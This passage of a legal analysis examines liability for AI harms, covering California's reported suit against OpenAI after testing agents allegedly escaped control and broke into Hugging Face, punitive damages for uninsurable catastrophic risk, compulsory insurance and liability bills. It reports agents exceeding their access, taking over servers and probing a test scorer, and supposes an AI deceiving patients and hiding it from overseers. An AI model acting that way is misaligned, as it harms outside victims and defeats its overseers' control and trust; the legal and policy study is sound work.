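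A person who sues for damages asks for money to make up for a past loss, while a public official who sues over a public nuisance usually asks the court to abate it, meaning to end it or remove its source. The official does not need to calculate anyone's loss and may not need to wait until serious harm occurs. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a licensed hazardous-waste site and dig up the waste. The chemicals had not yet done serious harm, but the site lay above an abandoned mine, and there was evidence that the ground would sink and let them escape.

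A private victim can sue over a public nuisance only if it suffered a special injury, meaning one different in kind from the general public's. Hugging Face would have a good argument that it did, because the agents took over its servers, while most of the public has only been put at risk.

### The allegations in People v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the same two OpenAI companies on 16 November 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the filing is 31 pages long. The filing contains two causes of action, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance.

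The first concerns both OpenAI's conduct and its public statements. The state alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other people's systems without authorization. It also alleges that the company assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it deliberately removed protections from them and missed or ignored signs of escape. Unlike LASST, the Attorney General does not need to have lost money to sue.

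The claim about misleading statements also avoids the hardest question in LASST's case, which is whether anyone at OpenAI knew where the agents were. The state can win on this claim by proving that the statements were likely to deceive the public. OpenAI might reply that its customers use released models, which kept their safeguards, so promises about internal tests did not mislead them about anything they bought.

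For the nuisance claim, the state has to show that attacks on particular companies harmed the public. According to Reuters, the state alleges that OpenAI impeded Californians' use of property by disrupting local organizations and services. The state also alleges a wider injury in its complaint, arguing that governments, businesses and members of the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments, and that almost anything relying on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk.

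OpenAI's alleged admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times matters to this claim because it suggests the danger is continuing. But some of the incidents may have been minor, so the number alone is weak evidence of how serious the danger is. Reuters notes that in September OpenAI adopted a policy of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". An agent that took over OpenAI's own machines would also count as a loss of control, even if it interfered with no public right.

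### Weighing the value of the tests

IBTimes UK reports that California argues "unsafe testing" is worth less to society than the damage it could do to companies, public bodies and internet users. The word "unsafe" matters a great deal because it affects which benefit the judge weighs against that damage. OpenAI has a strong defence if the judge considers the value of testing AI models in general, since tests can reveal dangers before a model's release. But if the judge considers only the value of running those tests with poor isolation and little monitoring, the benefit to society may be almost nothing.

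The second comparison is fairer to the state's case, because the state wants OpenAI to test safely rather than stop testing. That comparison also makes the claim resemble negligence, because the evidence would concern alerts, restarts and the cost of precautions. Unlike a negligence claimant, though, the state would not need to prove that a particular omission caused a particular victim's loss.

A judge might hesitate to find a nuisance based on the harm known so far, because the confirmed damage from the July attack is mostly stolen data and repair work at one company. The state would probably need experts to explain how likely a worse escape is, and they would face the same shortage of records as experts in a negligence trial.

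### Lead paint and opioids

The most helpful precedent for the state is *People v. ConAgra* (2017). California cities and counties sued paint manufacturers over lead paint in homes, which poisons children. The appeal court upheld liability because the companies had promoted the paint for indoor use although they actually knew of the hazard. It rejected the argument that the inside of a house is purely private, and held that the community has a collective interest in safe housing. California could similarly argue that the public has a collective interest in a safe internet.

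The trial judge had ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to remove the hazard from homes. The appeal court limited the order to houses built before 1951, which later reduced the fund to $409 million. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019. The fund was meant to make homes safe in future, so owners who had already paid for the work could not recover their costs from it.

An Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million towards ending the state's opioid crisis. The Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed that decision in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), holding that public nuisance does not cover the manufacture, marketing and sale of lawful products. It reasoned that a manufacturer does not control a product after selling it, and that companies could otherwise be liable forever for what they sold. It also thought that harm from products rarely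 violates a public right.

The points about control and endless liability hardly apply to an unreleased model. OpenAI still had the models, set their tasks and could switch them off, so its conduct is closer to running a smoky factory than to selling a drug. California's case against OpenAI is also stronger on control than the paint case it would rely on as precedent, because the paint manufacturers no longer controlled the paint on people's walls.

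The Oklahoma court's concern about public rights is a bigger problem for the state. The court distinguished rights that everyone shares, such as clean water, from private rights that many people happen to hold. OpenAI could argue that a company's right to keep intruders off its own servers is private, however many companies hold the same right. *ConAgra* makes that argument harder to win in California. But the lead paint in that case was physically present in a very large number of homes, whereas OpenAI's agents have entered a small fraction of the computers they could reach. The state may do better to emphasise attacks on things the public uses in common, such as the code databases and informational websites mentioned in its complaint.

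### What California could win

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to develop and test its models safely. It also seeks civil penalties, disgorgement (giving up profits made through the alleged misconduct), and the return of money or property acquired through unfair competition.

That last remedy could benefit customers who paid OpenAI because of misleading safety claims, if the state can identify any. It would do little for Hugging Face, whose losses were the cost of repairs and staff time, not payments to OpenAI. The confidential files the agents took are loosely property, but returning copies would not undo the disclosure.

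IBTimes UK reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation proved at trial. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, the two named companies would owe at most $400,000 between them. If it counted the 700 agents that joined the July attack, they would owe $3.5 million. Both sums are trivial for a company of OpenAI's size.

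The claim about misleading statements could lead to much larger penalties, because a court might count each time a statement reached a customer as a separate violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. Judges must also consider how serious the misconduct was and what the defendant can afford.

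Disgorgement would be difficult to calculate because an internal test earns no money by itself. The state would have to connect the alleged misconduct to profits from released products, perhaps by arguing that skipping precautions let OpenAI develop them faster and at lower cost.

OpenAI gave its fullest reply to the Associated Press. It complained that the state had singled it out and said it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address misaligned model activity, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's instructions or goals. That effort may persuade a judge that a sweeping order is unnecessary, but it is not a defence to penalties for what the company had already said and done. IBTimes UK reported that no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke California law or created a public nuisance.

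Victims could still benefit from a victory for the state. Since *Bernhard v. Bank of America* (1942), California courts have sometimes prevented a party from disputing an issue that it lost in an earlier case against somebody else. If a judge found after a trial that OpenAI had knowingly caused unauthorized access, Hugging Face could try to rely on that finding. A settlement without admissions would produce no such finding. Victims also cannot safely wait for the state's case to end, because their own time limits continue to run. The lead paint litigation lasted from 2000 to 2019, whereas a federal computer-intrusion claim over the July attack would normally expire in 2028.

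### Florida's request to halt development

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes a case about ChatGPT, which the company allegedly marketed to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims for negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices. Unlike California, Florida asks for damages.

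Florida's nuisance claim also differs from California's. According to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, the state asks the court to find that OpenAI's "marketing, promotion, sale, and distribution" of ChatGPT is a public nuisance. That theory depends on a released product, so the Oklahoma opioid decision threatens it much more than it threatens a claim about internal tests.

On 28 September, Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction that would also cover unreleased models. Lotz says the request is to stop OpenAI from developing its technology further for now. Bot Mutiny describes it more narrowly, as a request to block the development of models without independent oversight. In that case, OpenAI could continue if it accepted outside supervision.

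Florida courts normally grant a temporary injunction only if the claimant is likely to win the case and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. The state's June claims concern people whom ChatGPT allegedly misled or injured, and proof that OpenAI marketed a chatbot deceptively would not establish that training its next model is unlawful. In *De Beers v. United States* (1945), the US Supreme Court held that a temporary injunction should not deal with matters wholly outside the issues in the lawsuit. A Florida judge who took the same view would expect the state either to connect its June claims to the training of the next model or to add claims about unreleased models.

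Some private groups want to go further than either state. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on 12 November nonprofits asked a California court to freeze the development of advanced AI that can escape human control. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a SpaceX company, and argue that the companies have no realistic way to prevent the catastrophes their own executives predict. A judge would find a freeze much harder to justify than an order requiring safer tests, because a freeze would also stop work that has harmed nobody, at companies with very different safety records.

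## Catastrophic losses: insolvency, punitive damages and compulsory insurance

Damages can deter a developer only up to the amount it can pay. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, calls a party "judgment proof" when it cannot pay all the damages it owes. Such a party takes too little care, and its victims are not fully compensated. To show how large a disaster could be, he cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States.

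### A company can lose only what it has

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets plans a test that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $50 million, because it cannot pay more than $50 billion. A precaution that halves the chance reduces the expected harm by $500 million and the developer's expected payment by $25 million. If the precaution costs $40 million, a strictly liable developer that cares only about money will skip it.

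The developer has even less reason to limit the size of a disaster. Reducing the possible loss from $1 trillion to $100 billion would save outsiders $900 million in expectation but save the developer nothing, because either loss would bankrupt it.

Negligence works slightly better in this example because, as the economist Steven Shavell explained in 1986, a careful developer owes nothing. Buying the $40 million precaution would therefore remove the whole expected payment of $50 million, not just half of it. This advantage depends on the court recognising that reasonable care required the precaution. It also disappears if the precaution costs more than $50 million.

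After a large enough disaster, there may be no working court to hear a claim, or nobody left to bring one. Weil told Filan that he counts these cases, along with losses too large for any company or insurer to pay, as "practically non-compensable".

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, takes about $20 billion to be the most that commercial insurers would cover for one AI company, and asks which companies could survive a liability of that size. Using figures from mid-2025, he concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, that many startups could not, and that OpenAI might or might not raise the money in time. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, and Reuters reported in September 2026 that it was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But OpenAI does not hold that amount in cash, and investors might abandon a company that had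 just caused a disaster.

Trout doubts that insolvency is the main problem. He suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because they are racing for a market they expect to be enormous. This is a good reason not to expect too much from financial incentives. But a $1 trillion loss would exceed the net assets of every company he examines, so the judgment-proof problem is still not small for a loss of that size.

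### Charging for a disaster that did not happen

Punitive damages normally punish outrageous behaviour. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would also use them to make a developer pay for a catastrophe that it risked but did not cause. The developer would pay after a smaller accident that revealed the same danger, because nobody could collect after the catastrophe itself. Weil would not require proof of malice or recklessness for these awards, and would combine them with strict liability.

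In his standard example, an AI model runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. Some patients become seriously ill and sue. The harm is limited, but the people who deployed the model could not have been confident that its deception would stop at one trial.

A jury would take four steps:

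1. It sets ordinary compensation for the patients' injuries.
2. It identifies the uninsurable catastrophes that the developer risked by training or deploying this model.
3. It multiplies the size of each catastrophe by its probability, as a reasonable person would have estimated it at the time, and adds the results.
4. It spread this total across the accidents that courts can compensate, with more going to accidents that have the same causes as the catastrophe.

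Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages that each claimant receives:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected uninsurable harm. CP is the claimant's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. EP is an elasticity that measures how much the precautions against this injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity for all the compensable harms.

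The formula works only if CT is the harm expected before the accident. Suppose the only compensable accident has a 1 in 100 chance of happening and would cause $10 million in damage. CT is then $100,000, so the victims together receive 100 times N. This is the right amount for deterrence because the developer pays in only one case out of 100.

Weil defines CT as expected harm but later describes the task as estimating how much harm the system has actually done. His example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) also leaves out the accident's probability. In it, an accident causes $100,000 of harm to each of a hundred patients, and the deployment also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. N is therefore $2 billion, and each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages. If the accident had a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the developer's expected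 punitive payment would be $20 million, which is 1% of the expected harm it imposed on everyone else.

### How rare warnings increase the award

Suppose a test has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, so the expected harm is $10 million. If the compensable accident had a 1 in 100 chance, the punitive award is $1 billion. Before the test, the developer therefore expects to pay $10 million in punitive damages, equal to the expected harm. A $4 million precaution that halves the chance of the catastrophe is worth buying because it reduces the expected payment by $5 million.

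The table varies the chance of the compensable accident. It assumes that the developer has $50 billion, and it leaves out ordinary compensation.

| Chance of the compensable accident | Punitive award needed | Developer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 billion | $5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 trillion | $500,000 |

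Once the award exceeds $50 billion, the developer is judgment-proof again. Weil describes the same limit as a ratio. If there are 1,000 warning accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with losses up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum, but only ten times that sum if there are ten. If the largest insurable sum is $20 billion, as Trout puts it, those limits are $20 trillion and $200 billion.

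The harm from human extinction would far exceed either limit. American regulators value a statistical life at about $10 million, so eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, without counting future generations. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction therefore has an expected cost of $80 billion. If the compensable accident had a 1 in 100 chance of happening, matching that expected cost would take an award of $8 trillion, more than any AI company could pay.

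The threat of losing everything would still deter a developer. But the threat would be the same whether the chance of extinction was one in a thousand or one in a million, so the developer would gain nothing in court by reducing the risk that much.

### Whether developers would suppress only the warnings

Weil told Filan that his scheme might work even if no accidents happened, because developers only need to expect accidents to be likely and expensive. He admits that it would fail if catastrophes usually came without warning. He also worries that developers might eliminate small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely.

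His formula partly deals with that second worry. If a developer makes the small accident rarer but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged, the award rises and the expected payment stays the same. The table shows that this works only while the developer can pay the larger award. Reducing the chance of the accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 cuts the expected payment from $10 million to $500,000, even though the catastrophe is just as likely. A developer that prevents the accident entirely pays nothing. The elasticity terms help by concentrating awards on accidents that share the catastrophe's causes, because those accidents are harder to prevent without also reducing the catastrophic risk.

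The attack on Hugging Face resembles another near miss that Weil described to Filan, in which a model gathers resources and takes over a server before people shut it down. However, METR found that the July agents were mostly trying to understand a test scorer, so experts would disagree about how much worse the attack could have been. Punitive damages are also only added to an ordinary claim, so Hugging Face would first have to win compensation for a loss that the law recognises.

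### Estimating a risk that nobody has measured

To estimate the chance of the catastrophe, Weil suggests that experts list the specific ways it could happen. One set of tests would estimate how likely the model is to be capable of each, and another how likely a capable model is to act that way. The results would give a minimum figure for N, because the list is bound to miss something. The jury would also need the chance of the smaller accident, which may be just as uncertain.

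The jury would have to judge both risks as they appeared before the accident. Yet Weil also argues that jurors are better placed than an earlier regulator because they have seen how the model failed. The two positions are compatible if the failure only shows the experts which dangers to examine and what the developer should already have known. Jurors may struggle to use the accident for that purpose without letting it raise their estimate of the risks.

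Even random jury errors weaken deterrence when some awards are too large to pay. Weil told Filan that juries do not have to be accurate, as long as they don't consistently err in one direction. But suppose the correct award is $40 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $10 billion or $70 billion. Although the average award is correct, a developer with $50 billion would pay only $30 billion on average.

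The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a fixed formula instead, in which damages rise with the number of danger signs on a checklist. Weil replies that many of the signs, such as self-improvement, are matters of degree, and that giving them equal weight is arbitrary. A statutory formula could still make awards more predictable, if someone found one that tracked the risk reasonably well.

Weil also points out that regulators have to estimate the same risks, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict to be. But they may not need as precise an estimate. Disconnecting a hacking test from the internet may be worthwhile whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, whereas a tenfold difference in the estimate changes the punitive award tenfold.

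### Malice and due process

Current law would not allow most of these awards. Section 3294 of California's Civil Code requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. To win punitive damages from a company, the claimant must also connect the misconduct to an officer, director or managing agent, so an on-call engineer's decision to let a test continue would not be enough by itself.

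A state legislature could change those rules but not the limits in the US Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer refused to settle claims against a customer after a fatal crash, exposing him to a judgment far above his policy limit. The Supreme Court overturned an award of $145 million in punitive damages, which came on top of $1 million in compensation. It said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would satisfy due process. In the clinical-trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation.

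*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is a bigger obstacle. An Oregon jury had awarded a smoker's widow about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that a jury may consider harm to other people when judging how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was, but may not punish the defendant directly for that harm. It added that the "potential harm" courts may consider when assessing the size of an award is potential harm to the claimant. The award Weil proposes would depend almost entirely on potential harm to people other than the claimant.

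Weil notes that some precedents allow punitive damages many times larger than compensation. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensation, partly because the defendant's fraudulent scheme could have cost its victim millions. He also told Filan that a statute might satisfy the Court's concern about fair notice, because developers would know in advance what they could owe.

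Notice would not fully satisfy *Williams*, which also rested on the unfairness of punishing a defendant for injuries to strangers that the defendant had no chance to contest. A legislature could try to meet that concern by requiring a full hearing on the catastrophic risk. A civil penalty for taking the risk, sought by a public official, might be safer, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

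Weil does not expect courts to make the change themselves. Shavell and fellow economist Mitchell Polinsky long ago proposed that courts increase damages when a wrongdoer often escapes liability, whether or not it acted maliciously. Weil acknowledges that courts did not adopt the proposal.

### Making developers insure

Weil also proposes that the state require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm the model could do and set the amount of cover. The developer could go ahead only if it found an insurer willing to sell that cover at an affordable price, or held enough capital of its own. This would give the insurer, a more cautious company, a say when a developer does not take the danger seriously.

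Trout (2024) adds in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the developers that most underestimate a risk are the most likely to take it. An insurance premium makes them pay now for a loss they think will never happen.

But insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else will pay for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer can counter it by inspecting the company, charging more for dangerous practices or refusing cover. Trout acknowledges that insurers have often done this badly. Some have underpriced risks to win customers, encouraged box-ticking or helped customers hide information. He also cites Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who warn, based on the record of cyber insurance, that insurers will struggle to price each AI company's risk.

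Weil's proposals for punitive damages and compulsory insurance conflict in California, where public policy bars insurers from covering punitive damages, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *PPG Industries v. Transamerica* (1999). Unless the legislature changed that rule, compulsory insurance would not help a developer pay the punitive damages Weil proposes. The insurer would also have little financial reason to worry about the catastrophe those damages were meant to prevent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 paper on AI insurance, notes that other scholars would limit or bar punitive damages.

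### What existing policies leave out

Trout describes three types of insurance that AI developers commonly hold or might rely on. Technology errors-and-omissions insurance may pay when a negligently built agent gives bad information or makes a faulty transaction. Commercial general liability insurance may pay when an agent inside a physical product injures someone or damages property. Some cyber policies may pay if an agent creates a security flaw or worsens a data breach.

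A claim by Hugging Face would fit awkwardly under all three, because Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test, most of its losses were not physical, and the breach was on its own systems. Coverage would depend on the wording of OpenAI's policies, which is not public. Few policies mention AI, and courts tend to interpret ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour, but insurers have begun to add exclusions for AI.

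Insurance is much less likely to cover catastrophes. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. A limit on each claim also caps what the insurer pays for a single underlying error, however many victims sue.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Electricity companies did not want to build reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers could not cover the worst case. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now provides two layers of money:

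| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the reactor site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Payments after the accident | The owners of all large power reactors | Up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge |

With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers total roughly $16 billion at the amounts in force since the start of 2024. Nobody in the industry has to pay above that total, and Congress has promised only to consider what further help victims need.

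The scheme also directs claims towards a single source of money. Its insurance covers anyone who may be liable for the accident, including suppliers, so victims do not have to work out which company can pay. International nuclear treaties generally go further and make the operator alone liable. In the United States, state tort law governs most claims, but in the most serious accidents operators must give up defences based on lack of fault. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) slightly oversimplifies this by describing American operators as strictly liable.

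No very large accident has tested the American scheme. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about 21.5 trillion yen, then around $190 billion, more than ten times the American fund. Kierans and colleagues point out that capping liability does not reduce the damage an accident can do.

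### Adapting the nuclear scheme to AI

Trout proposed in 2024 that developers should be strictly and exclusively liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Developers would have to carry insurance, and the law would cap their liability. He argues that insolvency already limits what developers can pay, so victims would gain from a legal cap above that limit combined with compulsory insurance. He doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful.

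Weil opposes a cap on liability because he wants developers to bear the whole risk, either directly or through insurers. He argues that a cap suited nuclear power because regulators knew how to make reactors safe, whereas no one knows what rules would make a very capable AI model safe. Trout replies that premiums for unlimited liability would be prohibitive. They disagree partly about purpose, since a cap helps insurers provide a dependable fund for victims but removes any reason for developers to prevent the part of a loss above it.

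In a 2025 article, Trout warns against requiring many companies to carry about $100 million of insurance each for a wide range of harms, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and do little to prevent them. He proposes instead that a few leading developers be required to carry at least $2 billion for specified catastrophes. They could not use a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would be unlikely to challenge its owner.

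Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit, but he expects the market to fail somewhere above $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year. He therefore wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, he would have the government make insurance companies provide the cover jointly. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though he says it did not fund the article.

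The nuclear industry offers some support for a mutual insurer. Members of its mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, must join an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. When one company ignored warnings, that body took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs. A similar body for AI could inspect tests that customers never see. But developers would be reluctant to let engineers on loan from their competitors carry out the inspections.

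Even a large mutual could run out of money. It could sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that outside investors know far less about the risk than developers. Friedman would make the other leading developers pay whatever the responsible developer could not. Each would contribute according to its risk, based on factors such as computing power and revenue from AI products. Developers would then have a reason to monitor each other and share safety research.

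Unreleased models are a difficult case for Friedman's proposal, because competitors cannot easily see what a developer is testing in-house. If the formula relied heavily on revenue, a company that earned little from products could also owe too small a share. Five equally wealthy developers could pay five times as much as one, but that would still not cover a loss on the scale of the pandemic.

### Whether insurance can cover training and testing

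Weil would require insurance for training as well as deployment, so cover could begin before anyone outside the company had access to the model. There is no practical reason to wait for a sale. The owner of a nuclear reactor needs insurance because it operates the reactor, whether or not it sells the electricity. Kierans and colleagues cite researchers' warning that developers may use their most advanced models in-house for long periods, with broad permissions and where regulators can't see them.

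The hard part is deciding what triggers the duty to insure. A rule that applied only on release would have missed the research prototype that drove most of the July attack. A rule based on the computing power used in training would be easy to apply, but would treat a spreadsheet exercise and a hacking test alike. Requiring cover whenever a developer runs a capable agent without its usual safeguards would be more precise, but the insurer would then depend on the developer to report each test. For a model still in training, the insurer would also have to base the premium on a forecast of the model's future capabilities.

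*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" under a policy. A definition that mentioned products or users could exclude an accident in testing. An insurer might also make cover conditional on keeping the agent off the internet, then refuse to pay if the agent gained access. British law deals with a similar problem in motor insurance by generally requiring the insurer to pay an injured person first and recover the money from the driver later, and an AI statute could do the same.

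An insurer with a right to inspect could also see internal alerts long before a claimant obtained them in court. It might not publish them, because they could increase the claims it had to pay.

### Liability beside regulation

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* replies to an article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung. As Weil describes their position, tort law has an important but secondary role, mainly filling gaps until governments regulate AI properly. They doubt that it can deal with very large harms, and worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. They also think that courts may adapt too slowly and that some developers may ignore the legal risk. They suggest the Price-Anderson Act as a possible model.

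Weil would rely mainly on liability because developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the companies that understand the technology best. It also gives them a reason to keep looking for better precautions, whereas a company can stop once it satisfies a fixed rule. He accepts that court cases may come too slowly, so he wants legislatures to set the liability rules in advance. He relies on compulsory insurance for developers that ignore the risk.

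He still holds this position. A notice from Harvard College (2026) for a talk that February lists strict liability, insurance that scales with capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

Weil and Ramakrishnan are closer than the title of Weil's article suggests. Weil accepts that liability cannot fund enough basic safety research, stop a developer from moving to another country, or protect a company's models from the most capable state hackers. He would consider requiring official approval for new models, as the United States does for drugs, if accidents that warn of a catastrophe turned out to be unlikely. Ramakrishnan wants regulation as well as negligence claims.

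Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung have the better argument about catastrophic risks from unreleased models. Weil's scheme applies only when someone outside the company is injured, and many near misses in testing will injure no outsider. The July agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster was as serious a warning as their break-in at Hugging Face, yet no outsider could have sued over it. A regulator could have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests if the law had required the company to report what happened.

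## Statutes and bills that extend, limit or remove liability

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already required large AI developers to report some safety incidents. But neither that law nor the similar laws that New York and Illinois have passed give victims a claim for damages. Bills that would give victims new claims have stalled, as has an Illinois bill that would protect developers from claims over the worst disasters.

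Whether a statute or bill covers an unreleased model depends mostly on what triggers it. A duty that begins when a company trains or uses a model applies to a test run, but one that begins when the company sells or deploys the model usually does not. The California and Illinois safety laws, for example, define "deploy" as making a model available to someone else, and exclude copies lent mainly for evaluation.

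| Measure | Trigger | Unreleased models? | Who may sue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | Careless design, or sale of a defective product | Unclear | Attorneys general and individuals | Not passed by August 2026 |
| Rhode Island bills of 2025 | Injury to someone who was not using the model | Probably | The injured person | Senate version died in June 2025 |
| Rhode Island H 8052 | Conduct that would be a tort if a human did it | Probably | The injured person | Sent to committee in February 2026 |
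| California SB 1047 | Training or use | Yes | Mainly the Attorney General | Vetoed in 2024 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Damage from an AI output and somebody's fault | Only in part | Injured people and companies | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Training or use | Yes | Attorney General; employees over retaliation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Development, deployment or operation | Yes | Attorney General | Takes effect in January 2027 |
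| Illinois SB 315 | Training or use | Yes | Attorney General | Signed in July 2026; main duties start in 2027 and 2028 |
| RISE Act (federal) | A professional's use of AI for a client | No | Removes some claims | Introduced in June 2025; apparently not passed |
| Illinois SB 3444 | A "critical harm" | Possibly | Removes claims | Sent back to committee in May 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Development, modification or use | Yes | Creates no claim | Signed in September 2026 |

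### Bills that would extend liability

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in the US Congress to create a federal product liability claim for AI. Its definition of "developer" includes anyone who designs or produces an AI system for their own commercial use. Its definition of "design" includes training, testing and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. Under these definitions, careless testing of an unreleased model counts as careless design.

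The rules on proof are less helpful to an outsider. Strict liability applies only if the product was defective "at the time of sale or distribution". For a claim of careless design, a later subsection requires proof that a safer design was available when the developer sold or distributed the product. A judge could therefore dismiss a claim over a model that nobody outside the company had received. Congress could fix this by adding the product's first use as an alternative to its sale, much as the EU's new product liability directive does.

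Supporters of the AI LEAD Act seem to have had ordinary products in mind. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compares AI with car brakes and aspirin, both products that people buy. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as introduced at the end of August 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

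Rhode Island's bills of 2025 would have covered unreleased models more clearly. Senator Victoria Gu, a sponsor, told What's Up Newp (2025) that the legislation dealt with cases in which an AI system "does something harmful that the user never intended". According to BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025), developers would have been strictly liable for injuries caused by models above certain thresholds of computing power and cost. The House version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), would have protected people who were not using the model, such as Hugging Face. It would also have barred developers from arguing that an AI system cannot have a mental state, so a victim could have relied on the model's apparent intent.

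A developer could still have avoided strict liability by proving that the model met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. That defence would have helped little after a break-in, which would breach the standard of care for a human in any job.

The 2026 version could leave some victims worse off than they are now. Under the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), meeting the human standard is "an absolute defense to liability, including liability under the common law". In the earlier example of the laboratory model with a faulty safety database, the poisoned neighbours can now sue the developer for its own negligence. Under H 8052 they would apparently lose, because the model had behaved as a careful human would. FastDemocracy's *HB 8052* (2026) lists the bill's referral to the House Judiciary Committee on 27 February as the latest action. BillTrack50's summary of what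 appears to be the same proposal defines a developer as someone who trains or fine-tunes an AI, which does not require a sale.

California's SB 1047 would have regulated the largest models before anyone used them. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. The bill relied mainly on the Attorney General, rather than victims, to sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened experts to advise on a replacement, according to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53.

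The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made existing claims easier to prove. National courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. Companies as well as individuals could have used these rules, so a French firm in Hugging Face's position might have benefited. But the disclosure rule used the definition of "high-risk" in the EU's AI Act, which mostly excludes testing before a system reaches the market. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

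### Safety laws for frontier developers

The laws of California, New York and Illinois regulate developers instead of creating new claims for victims. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

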